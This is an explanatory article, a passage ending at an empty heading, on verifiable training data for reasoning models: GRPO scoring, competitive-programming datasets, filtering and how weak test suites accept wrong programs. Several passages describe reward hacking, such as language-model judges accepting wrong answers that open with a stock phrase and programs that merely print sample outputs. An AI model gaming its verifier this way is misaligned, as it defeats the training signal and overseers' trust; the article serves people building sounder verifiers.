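# Verifiable training data for reasoning models: programming tasks and the quality of their tests

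## What verifiable data is and how a model learns from it

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released a preview of an early one, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Such models do best in mathematics, programming and logic, where problems take many steps and one mistake can make the answer wrong. Much of that ability comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts at a task, each attempt is scored, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

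The older method, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to reproduce a good answer to a problem token by token (a token is a word or part of one). Reinforcement learning needs only the problem and a way to score what the model writes. Verifiable data supplies both, because each task comes with a program that automatically checks whether an answer is correct.

That program is the verifier. For a sum, it can be a few lines of code that compare the model's final number with the stored answer. For a programming task, the verifier runs the model's program on a test suite, which is all the test cases for one problem. Each test case pairs one input with the expected output, or with a rule for judging the output. The model's program runs inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no harm. If more than one output would be correct, another small program, called the checker,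 judges the output.

In each training cycle, the training software draws a batch of problems, and the model writes several complete answers, called rollouts, to each. The rollouts differ because the model picks each token partly at random. The verifier scores every rollout, and the software then changes the model's parameters slightly to make high-scoring rollouts more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The next cycle uses the updated model.

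*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one such run. DeepSeek trained a first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, which produced about 5.3 million answers to score. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest whose answers are all numbers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This is pass@1, the probability that a single sampled answer is correct, averaged over several samples. The model saw no worked solutions at this stage, but its base model had already been trained on a large amount of mathematics and code. Reinforcement learning selects among the answers a model produces, so it needs some plausible ones to start with, and DeepSeek credits that earlier material with the model's ability to produce them.

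### Where the score comes from

People can grade almost any kind of answer, including essays, but grading 5.3 million attempts at contest problems by hand is impractical, and on many tasks the grade depends on who gives it. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, a scientist calls human preference an imperfect target for this kind of training because it is subjective, whereas mathematics and code problems have verifiable answers.

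Engineers usually avoid this cost by training a reward model, a second neural network that learns from comparisons between answers to predict which one a person would prefer. Reward models are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that taught chatbots to be polite and helpful. A reward model is fast and can score answers on subjects with no right answer, but it only approximates human judgment. Among millions of attempts during training, some will score well for bad reasons, and each update makes attempts like those more likely too. This is called reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of solving the task.

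DeepSeek used both kinds of score in one project. For reasoning tasks it avoided neural reward models, saying that it had seen reward hacking in large-scale runs and that retraining the models takes a lot of computing. For helpfulness and harmlessness, where no automatic check exists, it did train reward models, but it used these preference rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because more steps risked reward hacking. To get consistent comparisons for training the helpfulness model, DeepSeek had another language model judge each pair of answers four times with the order shuffled, averaged the results, and discarded pairs where the difference was small.

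Comparing two numbers gives the same verdict on the same answer every time, and the check does not become less reliable as the model changes. Automatic checking is also fast, though its speed depends on the task. *AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a training study from the chip maker Nvidia, reports that verifiers running on 64 parallel processes took about 3.9 seconds to check 1,024 mathematics answers and about 552 seconds to check 1,024 programs. At those speeds, DeepSeek's 5.3 million answers would take under six hours to check if they were all mathematics and about 33 days if they were all programs, which is still far less time than human graders would need.

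Automatic checks also leave fewer openings for exploitation, though some remain. Code that compares two numbers is unaffected by the wording around them, but a language model acting as a judge can be misled by it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that such judges accepted between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers when the answer began with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step.

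Training with automatic checks suits only some kinds of task. DeepSeek found no dependable automatic reward for writing, so for such tasks it used human-annotated examples and a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Software engineering tasks can be checked automatically, but the checks run so slowly that the company did little large-scale reinforcement learning on them, and it reports that DeepSeek-R1 improved little over its predecessor there. A reward based on an automatic check also reflects only the qualities that the check measures. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reach correct answers through reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese halfway, and nothing in its reward for correctness discouraged this. DeepSeek later added a separate reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

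### From scores to an update

Training methods convert each raw score of 1 or 0 into an advantage, a number that sets how strongly the update makes a rollout more or less likely. The raw score is not enough because a correct answer should be reinforced strongly when the model almost always fails the problem, and little or not at all when the problem is easy.

The standard method before 2024, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), does this with a forecast. A second network, the value model, estimates how much reward to expect, and an answer counts as good if it beats the estimate. The value model is usually about as large as the model in training, so it is expensive, and it has the awkward job of predicting from half an answer whether the whole will turn out right. Shao and colleagues did away with it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples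 a group of $G$ rollouts for the same problem and measures each against the rest of the group. If $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation.

If two of a problem's eight rollouts are correct, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct rollout has an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one has $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The eight advantages add up to zero because the two large positive values balance the six smaller negative ones. (Some software divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the standard deviation, which gives +1.62 and −0.54 and makes little difference.) Because every advantage depends on the group mean, one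 incorrect reward would change all eight advantages.

The same arithmetic for other groups of eight shows how the method weights success by its rarity:

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

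In the first and last rows, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator is zero for every rollout. The standard deviation is also zero, so the software either adds a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero or skips the group. Either way, the model learns nothing from the rewards, and the computation used to generate eight long answers is wasted. A problem far too hard for the model is therefore as useless for training as one it has mastered.

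How often this happens depends on the size of the group. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight rollouts fail with probability $0.95^8$, or about 66%. With 16 rollouts the figure is 44%, and with 64, the number used in *DeepSeekMath*, it is under 4%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that practitioners often use far more samples per problem with GRPO than with other methods, since a rollout is useful only in comparison with the others in its group. Others filter the data instead. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes a training run that kept only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. Chen and colleagues, who used 8 or 16 rollouts, removed a problem from the later stages of their mathematics training once the model solved it in more than 6 of 16 attempts.

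What the update does with the advantage is easiest to see in the stripped-down version that Chen and colleagues used, where the change to the model's parameters $\theta$ follows the direction

$$\frac{1}{\sum_{i}|o_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})$$

averaged over problems. Here $q$ is the problem, $o_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of rollout $i$, $|o_i|$ is the rollout's length in tokens, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to that token after everything before it. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ points towards parameters that make the token more likely. A positive advantage moves the model that way and a negative one moves it back.

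Most versions limit how much the model changes in two ways. Clipping limits how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability, and a penalty called the KL term discourages the model from drifting far from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek kept the penalty small and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, while Chen and colleagues dropped the penalty.

Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage $A_i$. If a solution fails because of an error in its last line, training also lowers the probability of the correct steps before it. Likewise, training reinforces the mistakes in a solution that succeeds by luck. Training corrects for this only over many rollouts, because good steps appear more often in solutions that succeed.

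The main reason to use GRPO instead of PPO is that it needs fewer computing resources. When DeepSeek compared the two on a set of mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse with its usual settings, but carefully tuning one setting brought it nearly level with GRPO.

### From unit tests to reasoning models

Well before anyone spoke of reasoning models, researchers were rewarding models for code that ran correctly. *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023) describes the first steps, both taken in 2022. CompCoder rewarded a model for code that compiled, and CodeRL then rewarded code that passed unit tests, which are small tests of what a piece of code should do. In *CodeRL*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2022) set the reward at −1.0 for a program that did not compile, −0.6 for one that crashed when run, −0.3 for one that failed any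 test and +1.0 for one that passed them all. They objected to plain imitation because it ignores the tests, which determine whether a program works. They also trained a second network, a critic, to predict the outcome and so give feedback on individual tokens.

The results were modest by later standards. On APPS, a demanding benchmark of programming problems, the best models solved a little over 2% of problems with one attempt and a little over 20% with a thousand. Later projects kept the idea but changed the training. According to *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026), StepCoder began with shorter subtasks to make rewards more frequent, and RLEF ran the model's code and showed it the results over several turns.

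The other parts of the approach appeared in 2024. In February, *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO but still used a learned reward model for scoring. In September, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* announced o1 and reported that its performance kept improving with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. In November, Lambert and colleagues gave the approach its current name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in *Tulu 3* (2024). They kept the objective used in training from human feedback but replaced the reward model with a verification function for mathematics and for instructions where a program can check compliance.

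Two months later, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 by combining GRPO with automatic checks on a large scale. It also published a description of the reward, so R1 is stronger evidence than o1 of what such checks can do. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), a researcher calls the model "quite influential" among her colleagues.

By 2026 the method had become an ordinary research tool. *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on evolving new training problems, introduces RLVR as background, with stored answers for mathematics and test suites for code. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) applies the 2024 advantage formula unchanged, with a rule-based verifier, to models that call tools while doing mathematics. *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026), a paper on more efficient fine-tuning, uses RLVR for its work on reasoning. *SPT* (2026) reports GRPO with verifiable rewards on a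 model of 360 million parameters, less than a thousandth the size of DeepSeek-R1. These papers show that the practice is common across quite different research questions, but they do not report how many models are trained this way or how large a share it has in the training of commercial systems.

### Mathematics, proofs and programs

Some checkable tasks can be checked more thoroughly than others. Mathematics problems with a single final answer are the simplest to check. DeepSeek used about 26,000 of them and gave a reward of 1 if the model's answer matched the reference and 0 if it did not. The verifier checks only the final answer, so a correct number reached by faulty reasoning earns full reward. This problem is worse with multiple-choice questions, because a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. DeepSeek used 22,000 science questions with four to eight options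 each, while Chen and colleagues excluded multiple-choice questions from their mathematics data.

A checker can also make the opposite error and reject a correct answer because of its notation. Cai and colleagues give the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 because the stored answer is 1/3. They also cite an analysis of one mathematics dataset in which more than 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker had marked wrong were correct. Symbolic algebra software catches many of these errors, but not all.

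A proof has no final number to compare, and DeepSeek left proofs out of its training data because their correctness is hard to determine. That is true of proofs in ordinary prose, but a formal proof can be checked automatically. It is written in a language such as that of the proof assistant Isabelle, and a small, trusted program confirms that every step follows from the ones before. If the program accepts the proof, the statement holds in every case it covers, which is the strongest guarantee any verifier can give. The difficult part is translating the problem into the formal language first, because if the translation is wrong, the checker will certify a proof of the wrong statement.

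Programs lie between the two. Like a theorem, a programming task is general, since it asks for a procedure that gives a correct output for every permitted input. But the verifier only runs the program on some inputs and checks the outputs, which doesn't prove that the program is correct. Suppose the task is to print the largest number in a list, and the model's program keeps a running maximum that starts at 0. The program is right for every list that contains a positive number, but for the list −5, −2 it wrongly prints 0. If every list in the test suite contains a positive number, the suite will accept the program, however many lists there are.

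Testing a program on every possible input is impractical. A task that takes two whole numbers between one and a billion has $10^{18}$ possible inputs, and at a million runs per second a full check would last more than 30,000 years. A suite of fifty test cases covers only fifty of those inputs, so passing it is evidence that a program is correct, but not proof. It is good evidence if the fifty inputs are well chosen. A single failed test, however, shows that the program is wrong, provided that the test itself is right.

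A compiler establishes only that a program is well formed. A test suite has to check whether the program solves the problem, and it can miss errors. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) is therefore too generous about code when it groups compilers with formal proof checkers as verifiers that a model cannot trick.

The verifier can therefore make two kinds of error. A false positive is a wrong program that the verifier accepts, like the one that starts its maximum at 0. A false negative is a correct program that the verifier rejects, for instance because a test case has the wrong expected output. Cai and colleagues write $\rho_0$ for the false positive rate, the probability that a wrong answer gets a reward of 1, and $\rho_1$ for the false negative rate, the probability that a correct answer gets 0. A correct answer then gets $1 - \rho_1$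 on average and a wrong one gets $\rho_0$, so the gap between these averages shrinks from 1 to $1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1$. With $\rho_0$ at 0.2 and $\rho_1$ at 0.1, for example, the gap is 0.7.

The 38% in the mathematics dataset is the share of rejected answers that were correct, so it differs from $\rho_1$, the share of correct answers that were rejected. If a checker accepts 600 answers, all of them correct, and rejects 400, of which 152 were correct, then 38% of its rejections are mistaken, but $\rho_1$ is 152 out of 752, or about 20%.

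This model assumes that verifier errors are random and independent of the answer's content. The paper acknowledges that real verifiers do not behave this way. Test suites fit the assumption especially badly, because a suite that misses a bug once will miss it in every later rollout that contains the same bug. The bug is rewarded each time, so the error does not average out.

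## Choosing competitive-programming problems

Programming contests supply most of the coding problems for this kind of training, because a contest problem has to be precise enough for a machine to judge. Contestants submit each program to an online judge, a server that runs it on hidden tests and reports whether it passed. Codeforces, one of the largest contest sites, holds contests every week.

### What a contest problem contains

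*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) uses a Codeforces problem called Backspace as its example. The program receives two strings of lowercase letters, *s* and *t*. Someone types *s* one character at a time but may press backspace in place of any character, which deletes the last character still on the screen, if any. The program must print YES if the result can be *t* and NO if it can't. With *s* = ababa, the answer is YES for *t* = ba, because pressing backspace instead of the first and fourth characters leaves ba, and NO for *t* = bb, which no choice of keys can produce.

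The statement, which a trainer uses as the prompt, explains all this and specifies the input and output formats. It also limits the input to 100,000 pairs of strings, with 1 to 100,000 letters in each string and at most 200,000 letters in total. These limits define which inputs the tests may use. A program that crashes on an empty string can still be correct, since no legal input contains one.

Backspace also has a time limit of 2 seconds and a memory limit of 256 megabytes, so a solution must be efficient to count as correct. If both strings have 100,000 letters, a program that compares every position in one with every position in the other needs $10^{10}$ steps, far too many for two seconds.

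The problem statement ends with sample tests, usually one to four according to *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026). These show the format and catch gross errors, but they appear in the prompt, so the model could write a program that just prints their answers. To verify solutions, the judge relies on hidden tests, which cover the edge cases and large inputs that the samples leave out.

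Finally, the site keeps an archive of submissions with their verdicts. In CodeContests, the dataset that Li and colleagues built, the average training problem has about 490 programs in C++, 280 in Python and 150 in Java. Between a quarter and a half of them are correct, depending on the language. An accepted program can serve as a reference solution, a program trusted to compute the expected output for any new input. The rejected programs contain mistakes that people make, so a dataset builder can check whether a new test suite catches them. Codeforces adds a difficulty rating (1500 for Backspace) and topic tags, which help sort problems.

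The hidden tests are the hardest part to get. Most contest sites do not release them, and Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, call this the obstacle to turning the many published problems into training data. Codeforces shows tests on its results pages after a contest, but according to Li and colleagues it cuts off any longer than about 400 characters. A Backspace test that exposes a slow program might have 200,000 characters, so anyone copying tests from the site misses the ones that check speed.

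Some contest organizers release their official tests, including the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO) and the Japanese site AtCoder. He, Choi and colleagues (2025) used the AtCoder tests in *HARDTESTGEN*. For Codeforces, they submitted programs to the site and recorded the verdicts. This method can check a few thousand programs, but it is much too slow for scoring rollouts during training.

### The main collections

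Dataset builders have therefore made most of their tests themselves. The table compares six collections. The counts for APPS and TACO come from Wang and colleagues.

| Collection | Problems | Source of the problems | Origin of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS (2021) | 10,000 | Programming websites | Copied from the web |
| CodeContests (2022) | 13,610 | Codeforces and older datasets | Copied from Codeforces, plus altered versions of existing tests |
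| TACO (2023) | 26,433 | Ten websites | Inputs written directly by a language model |
| CodeContests+ (2025) | 11,690 | CodeContests after filtering | Generator programs written by a language model |
| HardTests (2025) | 47,136 collected, about 26,600 with tests | 13 websites, partly through CodeContests and TACO | Inputs and generator programs written by a language model |
| rStar-Coder (2025) | 418,314 | 37,754 written by people, 380,560 by a language model | Generator programs written by a language model |

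The dataset sizes are not directly comparable. The 47,000 often given for HardTests is the number of problems He and colleagues collected. About 32,500 of those had a reference solution and used standard input and output, and the test-writing process succeeded for 26,600. In *rStar-Coder* (2025), a language model wrote 91% of the problems. The human-written part began as 57,215 problems from sources including APPS, CodeContests and TACO, so adding up the table's rows would count many problems several times.

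Several training projects from 2026 used far fewer than 418,000 problems. *PaCoRe* (2026) describes about 29,000 from contest sources and older collections, plus 14,000 from recent open datasets. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) trains on roughly 10,000 proprietary problems, and *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* uses about 12,200 from CodeContests. Old collections stay in use because the problems don't go out of date and a builder can replace the tests, as Wang and colleagues did.

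### Filtering the problems

Before writing new tests, Wang and colleagues cut CodeContests by 14%, from 13,610 problems to 11,690. They began by removing problems with no statement, and also removed those with copying errors, unclear requirements or no stated input limits. A damaged statement can be worse than a missing one because it can mislead the model. If copying turns $10^5$ into 105, the model may reasonably write a slow program, which then fails tests with inputs up to $10^5$. Without input limits, nobody can tell which test inputs are legal. The filter discards little of value except problems that someone could have repaired by hand.

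The next step is to remove interactive problems, in which the program exchanges messages with the judge, for example to find a secret number by asking whether it is larger or smaller than each guess. A fixed list of inputs and outputs can't test such a program, because each of the judge's replies depends on what the program just asked. Removing these problems avoids meaningless verdicts, but it also removes practice in planning what to ask.

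Chen et al. also dropped problems with more than one correct answer, since a plain comparison of outputs would reject valid solutions. For example, one Codeforces problem asks for any two different numbers in a range such that one divides the other, and most ranges allow many pairs. A short checker can judge the answer without knowing which pair the reference solution chose. He et al. wrote such checkers with a language model. Excluding the problems that needed one would have removed 25.4% of their collection.

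Wang and colleagues removed problems that require an image to understand, which a text-only model can't solve. This filter probably affects geometry and grid puzzles most. The team also removed joke problems from April Fools' Day contests and problems that require reading and writing files.

The requirement for at least one correct submission removes many more problems. Without a reference solution, the builder has no trusted way to compute expected outputs. Only 68% of the problems that He and colleagues collected had a reference solution. *rStar-Coder* lost a third of its human-written problems to this rule and the removal of duplicates. The rule probably removes a larger share of very difficult problems, which few people solve, and of problems from smaller sites with limited archives.

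A program labelled correct may be wrong. He and colleagues tried to write tests for 32,500 problems, and for 6.6% of them every reference solution turned out to be faulty. Some of the reference solutions they used came from TACO, where "verified" means only that the program passed TACO's own tests.

### Duplicates and benchmark overlap

The same problem often appears on several sites and in several datasets. Duplicates give it extra weight in training, and if one copy is in the evaluation set, the model may score well because it has already trained on the problem. The same risk applies to public benchmarks, especially LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems that many training studies use to compare models. Removing training problems that also appear in a benchmark is called decontamination.

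He and colleagues compared every problem in their collection with every LiveCodeBench problem. For problems from different sites, they split both statements into overlapping three-part sequences, called 3-grams, and computed the Jaccard similarity

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is the number of sequences that the two statements share, divided by the number that appear in either. Above 0.7, they treated the two as the same problem. If each statement has 300 distinct sequences and they share 250, the similarity is 250/350, or 0.71, and the training copy goes. If they share 240, it is 240/360, or 0.67, and it stays.

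Duplicates within the same site were identified by the site's own problem numbers rather than by comparing text, because contest authors sometimes turn an old problem into a harder one by changing a few words. A text comparison would wrongly treat the two as duplicates and delete one.

Text comparison also misses problems that someone has translated or retold with a new story. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a training recipe from Amazon, gives some idea of the scale. An exhaustive search for eight-word phrases shared between fine-tuning data and mathematics and knowledge benchmarks found 26 contaminated pairs. The team then used a neural network to find passages with similar meaning and checked the candidates by hand, which turned up 42 more. The phrase search also flagged 11,874 samples against one software engineering benchmark, but the team traced these false alarms to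 generic testing code and kept the samples.

A simpler safeguard is to split the data by date. Li and colleagues trained only on material published by 14 July 2021 and tested on problems that appeared after 21 September. This guards against both exact and reworded copies, as long as the contest problems were new, but it excludes recent material from the training data.

### Selecting by difficulty

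A model learns nothing from a problem, even a clean one, when all its rollouts earn the same reward, so builders look for problems that the model solves only some of the time.

Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 attempt each problem eight times and used the number of failures as a difficulty score from 0 to 8. They removed every problem with a score of 8, and 8,520 problems remained after this and other filters. A problem that R1, with 671 billion parameters, solves once in eight attempts may still be too hard for the models they were training, which had 7 and 14 billion. They therefore started the 7-billion model on problems with scores up to 5 and the 14-billion model on problems with scores up to 7. Both models later moved to the full set, from which the team dropped relatively easy problems after each pass. Chang and colleagues similarly remove problems that the model already solves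 and, at most stages, those it never solves.

Chen and colleagues' best evidence for this kind of selection comes from mathematics training. Starting from a model that scored 62.2% on the 2024 AIME, they compared training on all 49,000 problems with training on about 2,200 that the model had solved in at most 6 of 16 attempts. Training on the full set raised the score to 63.3%, while training on the smaller, harder set raised it to 65.9%. They estimate the standard error of such scores at about 0.7 points, so the difference is probably real, though it comes from one model at one stage of training.

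Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2025) concentrated much more heavily on hard problems in *DRIVE*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model at Tencent, first on about 9,000 contest problems with 8 rollouts each. In the second stage, they used only the 72 problems with the lowest pass rates from a set of 175, then the hardest 50 and finally the hardest 25. They sampled many more rollouts per problem in this stage (the paper gives both 64 and 80), which makes at least one success per problem more likely.

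They tested the results on recent contests that took place after they had collected their data:

| Training | LeetCode, 32 problems | Codeforces, 33 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 57.8% | 11.5% |
| The 9,000 problems only | 59.2% | 10.2% |
| All 175 second-stage problems only | 29.6% | 10.5% |
| The hardest second-stage problems only | 55.0% | 14.2% |
| Both stages | 65.3% | 18.2% |
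| Both stages, with 109 more hard problems | 67.8% | 18.8% |

Training on a broad set of problems and then on hard ones gave the best results, but the table is weaker evidence for the effect of difficulty alone than it appears. The second stage changed the number of rollouts and the maximum answer length as well as the problems. On Codeforces, the rise from 11.5% to 18.2% is about two more problems solved out of 33. Zhu and colleagues attribute the collapse on LeetCode in the third row to easy problems, but that run also had a shorter maximum answer length than the full method's second stage.

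A model may fail to improve on a problem even when its groups of rollouts contain both successes and failures. In a small experiment with four problems and 8 rollouts per problem, the success rates on two problems rose from 15.6% and 22% to about 80% within 60 steps. Another stayed at 12.5% throughout, even though about two in three groups contain a success at that rate and so give the model a training signal.

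### When no attempt succeeds

If DeepSeek-R1 fails a problem eight times, the problem may be very hard, its tests may reject correct programs, or its statement may be damaged. Chen and colleagues inspected questions in their mathematics data that R1 consistently failed, and often found ambiguous wording or scanning errors. That is a good reason to discard such questions in bulk, although eight attempts are too few to tell a broken problem from a very hard one.

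Suppose a pool of 1,000 problems contains 50 broken ones, whose tests reject every correct program, and 100 sound ones that R1 solves on 5% of attempts, while R1 solves the rest easily. After eight attempts, about 116 problems remain unsolved, and 66 of them are sound. Removing all 116 would discard more sound problems than broken ones, and those sound problems would be the hardest in the pool. Making 64 attempts takes eight times as much compute, but leaves only about 4 of the sound problems unsolved alongside the 50 broken ones.

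An easier check is to run the new tests on archived programs that the original judge accepted. If those programs fail, the tests are probably wrong. If they pass, the tests are probably not at fault, but the problem statement still could be, because the people who wrote them read the original and the model may have read a damaged copy.

The opposite mistake happens with easy problems. A pass rate depends on both the model and the tests, so if all eight attempts pass, the model may have mastered the problem, or the tests may be too weak to catch its errors.

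Unsolved problems can also become solvable during training. After reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model that Chen and colleagues trained solved 30 problems in one version of LiveCodeBench, and 23 in another, that it had previously failed in all 64 attempts. A builder who removes every unsolved problem at the start should therefore try them again later. Zhu and colleagues lowered the risk of training on broken problems by taking their hard problems from LiveCodeBench, whose tests they considered comprehensive. They acknowledge that, as a result, the model's score on that version of the benchmark no longer measured performance on unseen problems.

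### The limits of contest problems

Contest problems cover a narrow part of programming. The program reads an input, computes an answer, prints it and stops. It may be more than a hundred lines long, but it stands alone, so the model never has to work within a large codebase or avoid breaking someone else's code. The problem statement also contains every requirement, unlike most customer requests for new features, and much of a programmer's skill lies in working out what is missing. Complete statements make automatic judging fair, so this limitation is hard to remove without weakening the verifier.

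The supply of problems is also finite. *rStar-Coder* drew on 11 sources, including two decades of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), and ended with 37,754 distinct human-written problems that had a reference solution. More than half came from Codeforces. A site that holds weekly contests with five to ten problems each adds only a few hundred a year. Training uses problems much faster than that. Chen and colleagues used 128 per step, so one pass through their 8,520 problems took about 67 steps.

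Language models can write more problems. In *rStar-Coder*, a model wrote 1.57 million new problems based on existing ones and their solutions, and 24% passed verification. Only 7% passed among those based on IOI problems, which are some of the hardest in the collection. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because problems based on LeetCode, a site for practising job interview questions, also passed at a rate of 7%. None of the new problems came with a human reference solution, so their expected outputs depend on agreement among programs that a model wrote.

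## How wrong programs pass and correct programs fail

Both kinds of verifier error can occur on one short problem, in which a program must print the largest sum of any non-empty block of neighbouring values in a list of whole numbers. The online judge CSES has it as a practice problem, *Maximum Subarray Sum*, with up to 200,000 values between $-10^9$ and $10^9$ and a time limit of one second.

A correct program can go through the list once. For each position $k$ it computes $s_k$, the largest sum of a block that ends there. That block is either the value $x_k$ alone or $x_k$ added to the best block that ends one position earlier:

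$$s_k = \max(x_k,\; s_{k-1} + x_k)$$

The answer is the largest of these sums. For the list 4, −1, 2, the sums are 4, 3 and 5, so the program prints 5.

### Three wrong programs

The first wrong program uses this method but stores the best sum so far in a variable that starts at 0, so it can never print a negative number. The correct answer is negative only when every value in the list is negative, so the program fails only on those lists.

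Another program tries every starting position and extends the block one value at a time. Its answers are always right, but its running time grows with the square of the list's length.

The last program uses the correct method but stores its totals in a signed 32-bit integer, which cannot exceed $2^{31} - 1 = 2{,}147{,}483{,}647$.

A model could easily pick up two of these mistakes from a textbook. *Time complexity*, a chapter of Laaksonen's *Competitive Programmer's Handbook*, solves a version of the problem that allows an empty block, so 0 is the right starting value. Its code also uses C++'s `int` type, which has 32 bits on most current systems. Submitting that code unchanged to CSES would repeat both mistakes.

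All three programs pass the five small tests at the top of this table, the first of which is CSES's own sample. Each of the last three tests catches exactly one program.

| Input | Expected output | Best starts at 0 | Quadratic time | 32-bit total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 3, −2, 5, 3, −5, 2, 2 | 9 | passes | passes | passes |
| 4, −1, 2 | 5 | passes | passes | passes |
| −3, 7, −2 | 7 | passes | passes | passes |
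| 2, −5, 6, 1 | 7 | passes | passes | passes |
| −8, −1, 5, −4, 5 | 6 | passes | passes | passes |
| −4, −7, −3 | −3 | prints 0 | passes | passes |
| 200,000 values, all 1 | 200,000 | passes | takes 20 seconds or more | passes |
| $10^9$, $10^9$, $10^9$ | 3,000,000,000 | passes | passes | prints 2,000,000,000 |

A list of 200,000 values contains $200{,}000 \times 200{,}001 / 2$ blocks, or about 20 billion, and the quadratic program does at least one addition for each. By the textbook chapter's estimate, a modern computer performs some hundreds of millions of operations per second. At 500 million, the program would need about 40 seconds. In the chapter's own timing test, a program of this kind took 5.3 seconds on 100,000 values. Doubling the length quadruples the work, so 200,000 values would take about 21 seconds. On the same machine, 40,000 values would take only about 0.85 seconds, so a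 test that large would still let the program pass.

In the last test, the first two values add up to 2,000,000,000, which fits in 32 bits. The third brings the total to 3,000,000,000, which on most machines wraps round to $3{,}000{,}000{,}000 - 2^{32} = -1{,}294{,}967{,}296$. The program compares this with the third value alone, starts a new block there, and finishes with 2,000,000,000 as its best sum. Large values alone do not expose the mistake. The program passes on the list $10^9, -10^9, 10^9$ because no total goes above $10^9$. The largest answer the problem allows is $200{,}000 \times 10^9 = 2 \times 10^{14}$, which fits in 64 bits.

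### Correct programs that fail

Suppose someone adds a test with an empty list and an expected output of 0. The problem rules out empty lists, so a correct program may take the first value as its initial best sum, and it will crash on this test. The wrong program that starts at 0 prints 0 and passes. Wang and colleagues point out that tests which break a problem's rules can cause false positives as well as false negatives.

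Other illegal inputs are harder to spot. Every legal value fits in 32 bits, so a correct program may read the values as 32-bit integers and use 64 bits only for the total. A test containing the value 5,000,000,000 would make this program fail, even though it handles every legal list correctly.

A legal input can still come with the wrong expected output. For example, a language model writing a test for a program that finds the largest sum of consecutive values might give 5 for the list −8, −1, 5, −4, 5, when the last three values add up to 6. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* reports that, of 1,039 model-written tests for APPS problems that the researchers could check against a trusted solution, 75.6% had the right output. The model had written those tests to expose bugs in particular programs, so their outputs may have been harder to get right than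 those of ordinary tests. People make mistakes too. According to Wang and colleagues, one problem in the 2007 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) had an incorrect test.

Time limits cause false negatives when the builder sets them for only one language. Suppose a C++ solution to the largest-block problem takes 0.02 seconds on the largest input, and the builder allows five times as much, 0.1 seconds. If the same method runs 20 times slower in Python, it needs 0.4 seconds and fails, though it would pass under CSES's one-second limit.

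The machine that runs the tests can also affect the result. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked programs by speed against a fixed set of human solutions. When they reran unchanged code on computers also used for training, its rank moved by 41.2 percentage points on average, because other work competed for the processors. Under these conditions, a correct program that runs close to the time limit can pass once and fail the next time. The team moved its timing runs to a separate cluster.

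Finally, suppose the problem asks for the first and last positions of the best block instead of its sum. For the list 2, −2, 2, the largest sum is 2, and three blocks reach it: the first value, the last value and the whole list. If the reference solution prints "1 1", a plain comparison rejects "3 3" and "1 3", which are equally correct. A checker avoids this by adding up the values in the block the program reports and comparing the total with the largest possible sum.

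Li and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of the validation problems in CodeContests accept more than one output. They still checked every program against a single output, the one most human solutions printed, and acknowledged that this could understate their model's performance. Accepting any output that a human solution had printed reduced false negatives but led to many more false positives. A checker can also be too lenient, for example if it confirms only that both positions lie within the list. *CodeHacker* (2026) rewrote the checkers used in its experiments because weak ones had given false verdicts.

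### Counting false positives by hand

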